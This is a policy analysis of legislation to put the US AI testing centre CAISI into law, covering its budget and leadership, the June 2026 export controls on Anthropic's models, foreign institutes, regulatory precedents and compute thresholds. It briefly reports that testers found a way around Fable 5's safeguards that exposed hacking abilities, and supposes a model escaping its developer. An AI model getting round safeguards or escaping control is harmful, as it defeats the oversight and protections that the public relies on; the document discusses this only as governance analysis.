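Capacity may be the most practical difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology assessed a plan for CAISI reviews with a similar deadline and concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as the agency could keep up with releases. The number of reviews should be manageable. If five developers each submitted four models a year, and every review took the full 60 days, the agency would be reviewing three or four models at any time. Finding specialists would be harder, because each review would need experts in both AI and either weapons or cyberattacks.

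Neither the Kill Switch Act nor Hawley and Blumenthal's bill authorises any money. The Kill Switch Act would give most of the work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Gottheimer has urged colleagues to make sure the agency has enough staff for its existing duties, which include helping to protect hospitals and water systems. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for it in fiscal 2027, only $77 million more than the year before.

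## Whether a statute secures the body, and whether it should enforce

The recent history of CAISI and of similar institutes abroad suggests that a statute would do more to help the centre survive than to bring it the extra money, steadier leadership and bigger say in decisions that supporters hope for. CAISI's whole appropriation for fiscal 2026 is less than a seventh of the $77 million increase that senators proposed for the cybersecurity agency.

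### CAISI's record since 2025

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This was a $10 million appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally finances government computer systems. The article puts the UK AI Security Institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* counts only the appropriation, so its budget ratio is about eight. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. CAISI's exact headcount is unverified.

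The centre has had no stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce official said the department had always regarded Fall's appointment as temporary, and that colleagues expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in early November.

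Outsiders can also see less of the centre's work. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements may still be in force. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

The centre kept working, and some of its output is still public. NIST lists an April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a joint exercise with the UK institute, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. It has also released guidance on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence". But a hospital or a legislator cannot learn from general guidance how a particular American model performed.

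Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre with him, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

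Critics fear that White House officials will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. The British institute has gained from being close to power, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It also puts findings where others can check them. Transformer reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on their latest models in mid-2026 listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Critics would worry less about CAISI's access to the White House if the centre could publish what it found.

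Meanwhile, in October Trump gave related work to a new Super Intelligence Force, set up to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, so none comes from Commerce or NIST.

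The companies that signed the September accord have promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Kratsios had wanted CAISI to focus on writing standards.

### The export controls of June 2026

The centre's limited influence was clearest when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

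Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies testing the release also found one, and that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. On 26 June, a second letter let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

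Officials had to stretch existing law to do this. The first letter relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The action also departed from Commerce's advice to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

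CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that this work had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people who had influence with the president. They included his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders.

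The centre did more to end the episode. It reviewed Anthropic's safeguards before Commerce withdrew the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that in over 99% of cases a new filter blocks the technique Amazon found. It adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

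If the researchers already held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June, their evidence gave little support for a worldwide shutdown. But they may have formed it later, and the account of their view comes from the company they were testing. A published assessment would have settled the question.

Anthropic has asked for a law on such cases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Codifying CAISI would not by itself create such a process. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, for instance, would have given the centre's director, Fall, a place in any White House process on AI policy, but Lutnick could still have sent the letter.

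The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it would bar officials from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act's emergency procedure. But the June letter cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same ground to avoid the procedure. A court would then have to decide whether that ground was a pretext.

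### Institutes in other countries

Most institutes abroad also began with an executive decision, and only two of the main ones have duties in legislation:

| Institute | Legal basis | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | government decision, 2023 | none |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | government decision, 2024; AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | none; the science ministry enforces the act |
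| EU AI Office | European Commission decision, 2024; tasks under the AI Act | investigations, with fines imposed by the Commission |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | government decision, 2024 | none |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | government decision, 2024 | none |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | government decision, 2025 | none |

Britain's institute is the best evidence that such a body can do without a statute. It has more money than CAISI, works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and, in Transformer's judgement, has more influence across government. Ministers had planned to legislate, and in November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body and make companies' testing agreements binding.

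Two years later there was still no such law, and the UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government could accept both proposals but set up the regulator elsewhere and leave the institute as a unit of the technology department.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, a month before its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The act lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. But it provides only that the science minister "may" operate the institute and that the government may contribute to its costs. A minister who lost interest could probably let it shrink without breaking the law. The ministry enforces the act and can impose fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

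The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, although it is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and the office does that work. If the Commission closed the office, it would still have to enforce those duties. That obligation may protect staff better than a clause establishing an office would, because companies, courts and member states expect someone to enforce them. The office had more than 125 employees in 2025, though only some dealt with the safety of advanced models.

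Japan's 2025 AI act created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister but imposed no fines, and the country's safety institute still rests on a government decision. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, and its national AI plan a week later chose to rely mainly on existing laws. We have not verified whether new bills to put any of the three countries' institutes into law were before their parliaments in late 2026.

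These cases show that an institute can gain money and influence without a statute. They are much weaker evidence on whether a statute would help CAISI, because they differ in too many other ways. A British government usually controls the House of Commons and can fund a unit it likes, while an American president needs Congress to vote the money. Governments are also more likely to legislate for institutes they already favour, so a statutory body might be well funded because of that favour rather than because of its statute.

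Comparing the US institute at two points in time gives clearer evidence. In late 2024 it tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its British counterpart and published the results. In 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing assessments. The institute had no statute in either year, so its legal form cannot explain the change. A new president's priorities probably do. This supports having a law as insurance, but only if the law covers what a hostile government would change.

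### What a statute would have prevented

Most of what went wrong at CAISI in 2026 would have been lawful under the June draft, the fullest of the bills on the centre. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would have had the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so Burns could still have been removed. The secretary would have had three months after the centre's creation to fill the post, but the draft sets no penalty for missing that deadline or for leaving the post empty later.

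The draft would have required the centre to publish periodic summaries of the audits it received, but not its own assessments of individual models. It did not prohibit the centre from lending staff to the White House. It would have barred the executive from formally abolishing the centre, but only for three years, after which the whole section would have expired.

A statute does not guarantee money either. According to Transformer's sources, members could not raise the authorisation in H.R. 9363 above $20 million because a House rule bars introduced bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Roll Call reports that Obernolte told the committee the centre would have too many responsibilities for that amount, but that he withdrew his $100 million amendment, citing uncertainty about the right figure rather than the rule. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects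 that with $20 million the centre could do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Congress can also defund a body that it has established by law. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise members on science, and stopped funding it in 1995. The office closed, though its founding act is still in force. The executive can dismantle such a body too. The US Agency for International Development had a basis in a 1998 statute, but in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed nearly all its staff and moved what was left to the State Department.

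Some clauses would protect the centre more than a bare statement that it exists, such as the fees in the June draft or a duty to publish model assessments by a deadline, with redactions. Under a publication duty, an official who suppressed a report would be breaking the law, and Congress could ask about a missed date rather than a vague change of policy. A fixed term for the director would be harder to make effective, because the president's power to dismiss officials comes from the Constitution.

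### Dismissal and independence

Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies by allowing the president to dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but has since narrowed that ruling. In *Seila Law* (2020) and *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it struck down the protection at agencies run by a single director. *Trump v. Slaughter*, the latest challenge, concerns an FTC commissioner whom the president dismissed in March 2025. The Court let her removal stand while it considered the case, and in December 2025 it heard argument on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Its final ruling is unverified.

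Even a ruling for the commissioner would not have made an independent CAISI easy to create. Congress could not simply give the centre a single head who was protected from dismissal and answered to nobody in the executive. It could try a commission of several members, the form at issue in *Slaughter*, or keep the director under the Commerce Secretary and limit the secretary's grounds for firing the director.

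The second design depends on what the director does. In *Seila Law* the Court left room for protecting inferior officers, who work under a superior below the president, from removal if they have limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The head of a small testing centre might qualify. An official who licensed verifiers and wrote binding rules almost certainly would not, so giving the centre enforcement powers could rule out one of the few ways to protect its director.

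The FRONTIER Act does not try to make its new Under Secretary for AI Security independent. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Most under secretaries, including the one who runs NIST, need Senate confirmation, but this one would not. Protecting the official from dismissal could create a constitutional problem. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the health secretary's power to appoint members of an expert panel, partly because he could dismiss them at will.

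Any independence these bills promise would therefore have to depend on ordinary safeguards, such as published findings, written reasons for decisions, stable funding and court review. A president could still replace the people in charge, but would find it harder to hide their findings.

### The argument for keeping NIST out of enforcement

Under the June draft, CAISI would have overseen the private verifiers. It would have licensed them, set rules on their conflicts of interest, read their reports on developers, referred suspected violations to the Attorney General, and suspended or revoked the licences of verifiers that did poor work. In the July bill, Obernolte and Trahan gave these jobs to the Under Secretary.

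The case against the June arrangement starts from the argument for voluntary testing, which is that developers share more with an office that cannot punish them. A NIST (2025) notice describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing. If the centre could also refer cases to the Attorney General, a company's lawyers might stop its engineers from asking for help with a worrying result.

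Standards could also suffer. NIST develops its voluntary standards with companies, universities and other users. If a draft standard were likely to become a condition of compliance, companies would have a reason to send lobbyists as well as engineers, and to argue for requirements their models already met. The damage could spread to NIST's work on cybersecurity and many other kinds of measurement, which relies on the same goodwill. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick promised companies in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it".

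Supporters of a stronger centre can reply that this trust has given it little influence. No company or federal agency has to act on the centre's findings, and developers can limit what it sees. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would have if companies also set up their own evaluations or hired outsiders. A power to license verifiers would give the centre one such role, since they would have to meet its requirements.

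The June draft also left enforcement mostly to bodies other than the centre. Verifiers would have inspected the developers, and the Attorney General would have brought any lawsuit. NIST already has a similar role in elections. Under a 2002 law, it evaluates private laboratories that want to test voting machines and recommends suitable ones to the Election Assistance Commission, which makes the formal decision. Congress could do the same for AI by having CAISI judge verifiers' technical competence and the Under Secretary decide whether to license them.

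A drafting problem in the June text shows why combining the roles is awkward. Like H.R. 9363, the draft would have barred governments from using information a company gave the centre under the centre's list of duties to regulate that company. The same list included receiving audit results and referring cases to the Attorney General, so a developer could have argued that its audit could not be used against it. A court would probably have avoided that reading because it would defeat the enforcement provisions, but companies that volunteered information would then have been unsure which disclosures were protected.

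### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

The most famous American case of separating promotion from regulation concerned nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian reactors and licensed them. By the early 1970s critics accused it of putting promotion ahead of regulation. At hearings on reactors' emergency cooling systems, scientists from laboratories working for the commission voiced doubts the commission had played down. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

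This precedent supports the FRONTIER Act's arrangement less than it first appears to. Congress separated promotion from regulation but left standards and enforcement with one agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which writes safety rules, licenses reactors and punishes violations. Congress also gave the commission a research office so that it would not have to depend on the industry or the promotional agency for technical evidence.

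On that view, the June draft was flawed because it required the centre to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI while also licensing those who judged its safety. Moving the licences to an Under Secretary only partly solves this, because the new official would answer to the head of a department whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have for this reason considered other departments for CAISI, including Energy, which already runs laboratories with classified facilities.

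Separating regulation from promotion also has a drawback. Supporters of nuclear power have long complained that a regulator with no duty to promote it gets blamed for accidents but not for plants that nobody builds. Congress responded in 2024 by telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to update its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. A separate AI regulator could develop the same bias towards caution, though some supporters would consider that the reason to have one.

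### Accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, began in 1967 attached to the Department of Transportation. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, so an investigator might have to conclude that another agency in the same department had approved a faulty part. Congress made the board fully separate in a 1974 law, reasoning that it could not do its job properly while tied to a body it might have to criticise.

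The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence but cannot fine an airline or change a rule. It makes recommendations, and the Transportation Secretary must respond within 90 days to any addressed to the department. Courts may not admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. That makes it easier for manufacturers to lend engineers to an investigation, although litigants can still bring the facts it uncovers to court in other ways.

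An AI incident could raise the same conflict. Suppose a model escapes from a developer whose framework met every federal minimum and whose verifier held a federal licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary who wrote the minimum requirements and licensed the verifier would also receive the incident report. An investigator in another office would find it easier to say that the requirements were wrong. CAISI could investigate if it had played no part in the licensing. The need for an independent investigator is a better reason to divide the roles than the general fear of losing industry's trust.

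Legal separation has not fully protected the US National Transportation Safety Board. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board kept its powers and most of its staff, and continued to publish its findings.

### NIST's building investigators

The closest precedent comes from NIST. After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, the first engineers to study the ruins had trouble getting the building plans, and scrap dealers had recycled much of the steel before anyone could examine it. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST send a team to investigate building failures that killed many people or could have.

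A team can enter the site, inspect records and take away evidence, and NIST's director can issue subpoenas. The team must work out the likely technical cause and recommend improvements to building standards. NIST cannot compel anyone to adopt them, and no part of a team's report can serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

NIST has used the act to investigate the collapse of the World Trade Center towers, a nightclub fire in Rhode Island that killed 100 people, and the collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. The World Trade Center investigation led to 31 recommendations. The private body that writes America's main model building code adopted several of them, including an additional stairway in very tall buildings. State and local governments then decided whether to put the new code into law and enforce it.

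NIST has had the power to compel evidence for more than twenty years and has still worked with the construction industry on voluntary standards. This undercuts the broad claim that any compulsory power would ruin its position. It does not test the narrower claim that a power to punish would do so, because Congress withheld that power.

The comparison with NIST's building investigations has limits. NIST investigates very few buildings and rarely depends on their owners for anything else, whereas CAISI would investigate the same few developers whose cooperation it needs for its ordinary tests. Building investigations also take years, while an AI developer may replace the model under investigation within months, so investigators would need to secure logs, weights and records of internal use quickly. They would also need more specialists than $10 million a year is likely to pay for.

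The 2002 act offers Congress a model for a middle course. CAISI could continue its voluntary tests and gain the power to compel evidence after a serious incident, and it would have to publish the cause. The Under Secretary would remain responsible for rules and licences, and the Attorney General would handle lawsuits. None of the bills combines the roles in this way.

However Congress divides the work, it will have to decide what information the offices may share with each other. If Congress passed both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, the centre might learn during a voluntary test that a model could help with a cyberattack, but H.R. 9363 would stop the Under Secretary from using that information to require better safeguards. The regulator would have to obtain the evidence again from the developer's audit, the developer's verifier or its own testers, and the FRONTIER Act authorises no money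 for such testers. An exception for imminent danger would reduce the risk, but it would also make developers who volunteer a little more careful about what they show.

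## Which developers the duties should cover

Congress has to decide which companies the duties cover, whichever office enforces them. Current laws and bills select developers by how much computation they use to train a model, their revenue, their spending on AI, or some combination of these. All three are proxies for danger, which nobody can yet measure well enough to write into a statute.

### What each measure misses

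Training computation has practical advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that data-centre operators may be able to check it. According to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, it also correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model.

But training compute leaves out what happens after training. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have sold models that do better when they use more computation on each answer, and none of that computation counts towards the 10^26 threshold. The measure also doesn't reflect how many people use a model, and it can overstate ability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find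 it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to the company's research. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a very capable model while staying below every revenue threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

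A spending test would count experiments as well as the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that experiments use more of developers' computing power than the final run does. But companies have some freedom in how they classify costs, and a company copying published methods may build a capable model cheaply enough to fall below the threshold.

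### Counting the computation

The usual estimate for training a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only that fraction.

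| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 (below the line) |
| Invented example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 (above the line) |

Developers of closed models rarely publish either input, so outsiders have to infer them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Performing 10^26 operations would cost between about $120 million and $560 million at the prices and chip utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's H800 chip.

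The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. These later stages used to take about a hundredth as much computation as pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), newer reinforcement-learning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining computation. This is probably how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training computation.

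A law that counted only pretraining would miss a growing part of the computation used to develop a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates that the later stages took 10% to 20% of the total. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, and the later stages make up 20% of the total. The total is then about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts every stage.

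The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the wording from the U.S. House of Representatives may cover too many developers. It adds the computation a developer uses to change a model to that of the "original training run", apparently even if another company did that training. A start-up that spent $10,000 adapting a large open model could then count as a frontier developer, and would have to publish reports and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends leaving openly available resources out of a developer's total, which would avoid this problem.

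The definition also doesn't address distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. *Practical Principles* would also count the larger model's training and abandoned branches of a project, because developers could otherwise leave out much of what they did.

Checking the total is even harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism in the EU, the United States or the UK for verifying the figures that developers report. The FRONTIER Act's auditors could inspect training records, but only at companies that already count as large frontier developers. If a company claimed to have stopped training its only large model at 9 × 10^25 operations, the auditors could not inspect its records to check.

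### How efficiency gains erode the line

Better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10^26 operations could be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The law would cover the first model but not the later ones, even though they are equally capable.

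Threefold algorithmic progress a year is a reasonable assumption, though perhaps a low one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a wider range, and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a halving time of 8.4 months for the computation needed in pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes later training stages and gives a much higher guess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure still.

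| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Equivalent of 10^26 a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | no single figure | 2 to 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 × 10^25 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 5 × 10^24 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's measures how little computation a later developer needs to match an existing model, which is the question that matters most for a threshold, but the data are thin. Models whose developers used a lot of computation inefficiently are easy to match, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI article objected that the headline sixtyfold result depends on a few such models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3.

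Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to changes that help large training runs more than small ones. It estimates that a decade of progress might amount to only a twentyfold gain at 10^16 operations, compared with a gain of thousands of times at the largest scales. These findings are tentative because they extrapolate far beyond the small models used in the experiments.

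Some leading models may already fall below the American compute threshold. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. GPT-4 is commonly estimated to have used 2 × 10^25 operations, so those models would have used less than 6 × 10^25. Their developers may still be covered because of a larger model, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to models above the threshold. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again, which would bring more of the best models back above it.

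### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them alone. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The case for letting officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it is that a fixed threshold covers more companies every year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. It projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold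 would spare companies that are no longer near the frontier and keep a small office from receiving more reports than it can handle. Investors would also know that officials could not extend the law to smaller firms without going back to Congress.

The case against a threshold that cannot be lowered is that efficiency gains reduce the computation needed to match a given model. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the first review would be due by 1 July 2029. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could by then match a model that had needed 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold even if those advances called for it.

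Protecting small firms is a better reason for the restriction on the dollar thresholds than for the one on the computation threshold. No matter how low the computation threshold was set, a company below the revenue and spending thresholds would owe only transparency and incident reports. The June draft had exempted every company with revenue of $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Congress could restore that exemption and let the Under Secretary raise or lower the computation threshold, but start-ups with large budgets and no revenue would then be exempt from all the duties.

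*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes covering developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would have to review the computation threshold on a fixed schedule and adjust it as it became a worse guide to models' abilities. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also considers regular updates by a capable body critical to any such policy.

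The compute threshold could also adjust automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines "frontier-connected" thresholds, which cover any model within a set distance of the largest one so far. If the largest took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the law covered everything within a factor of ten, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, since Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 includes only 11 new notable models within that range. But the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a larger model, so an older model would drop out of coverage even if it could still help someone make a pathogen.

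### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, would largely drop model thresholds. Their Carnegie Endowment paper suggests covering any company that spent more than, as an illustrative figure, $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole.

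Part of the argument for basing the duties on a developer's spending, rather than on its individual models, is that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the computation used to train its flagship model probably fell.

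Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. They compare AI developers with banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight.

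Company-level rules would also simplify reporting. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to define when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and report separately on big decisions made in between. Nobody would then need to decide what counts as a new model.

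One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. The authors reply that courts and regulators already look past such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. The drafting still matters, because the FRONTIER Act adds up affiliates' figures but defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

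Before the paper appeared, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had defended computation thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. A planned training run also gives officials a specific event to prepare for, while a budget shows only that a company is active. This is a good argument for asking developers about their training runs, but a less persuasive one for exempting a company that spends billions and keeps each run under the threshold.

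The hardest objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to it. Efficiency gains reduce both the money and the computation needed to match an older model, so a spending threshold could miss these developers just as a computation threshold could. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and think the largest developers would need their own rules in any case.

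The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between the two approaches, since a company's revenue and spending matter only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step. The Act would close more gaps if it covered any company that either trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent $1 billion in a year.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

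The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, so publishing them does not exempt a developer. Under the bill, publishing the weights of a model already on sale can also count as a substantial modification that requires a new report. But many open-weight models may have been trained with too little compute to be covered. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

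Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a federal rule made American companies restrict a dangerous capability, users might find something similar in an open model within a year. The rule would not contain the capability for long, but it would still allow time to repair vulnerable software.

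The bill's definition of a frontier developer includes companies operating in "foreign commerce", so it could cover a Chinese company serving American customers. Enforcing the duties against such a company would be hard. A court could fine it, but collecting the money would be difficult if it had no American assets, and auditors would need access to staff and records in China. Blocking its online service would not remove copies of its weights from American computers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the most advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight, which would give the United States some leverage over developers that need those chips but much less over those that can do without them.

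### Models used only inside a company

A threshold based on sales does not cover a model that a company never sells. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves such models out, and it would also be slow to cover new products because its revenue test looks at the previous year. A system launched in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the act might not apply to it until 2028, unless officials treated it as a version of an older product. Broadband Breakfast reports that the act's other test values training computation at American cloud prices. That test is better designed, because a company that owns its chips could not escape it by claiming lower costs.

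The FRONTIER Act applies to a developer from the start of training, whether or not it releases anything. The definition requires that a model be "used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company might argue that a model used only for its own research does not qualify. Courts read that phrase broadly, so the argument would probably fail. ARI would remove the doubt by defining deployment to include internal use.

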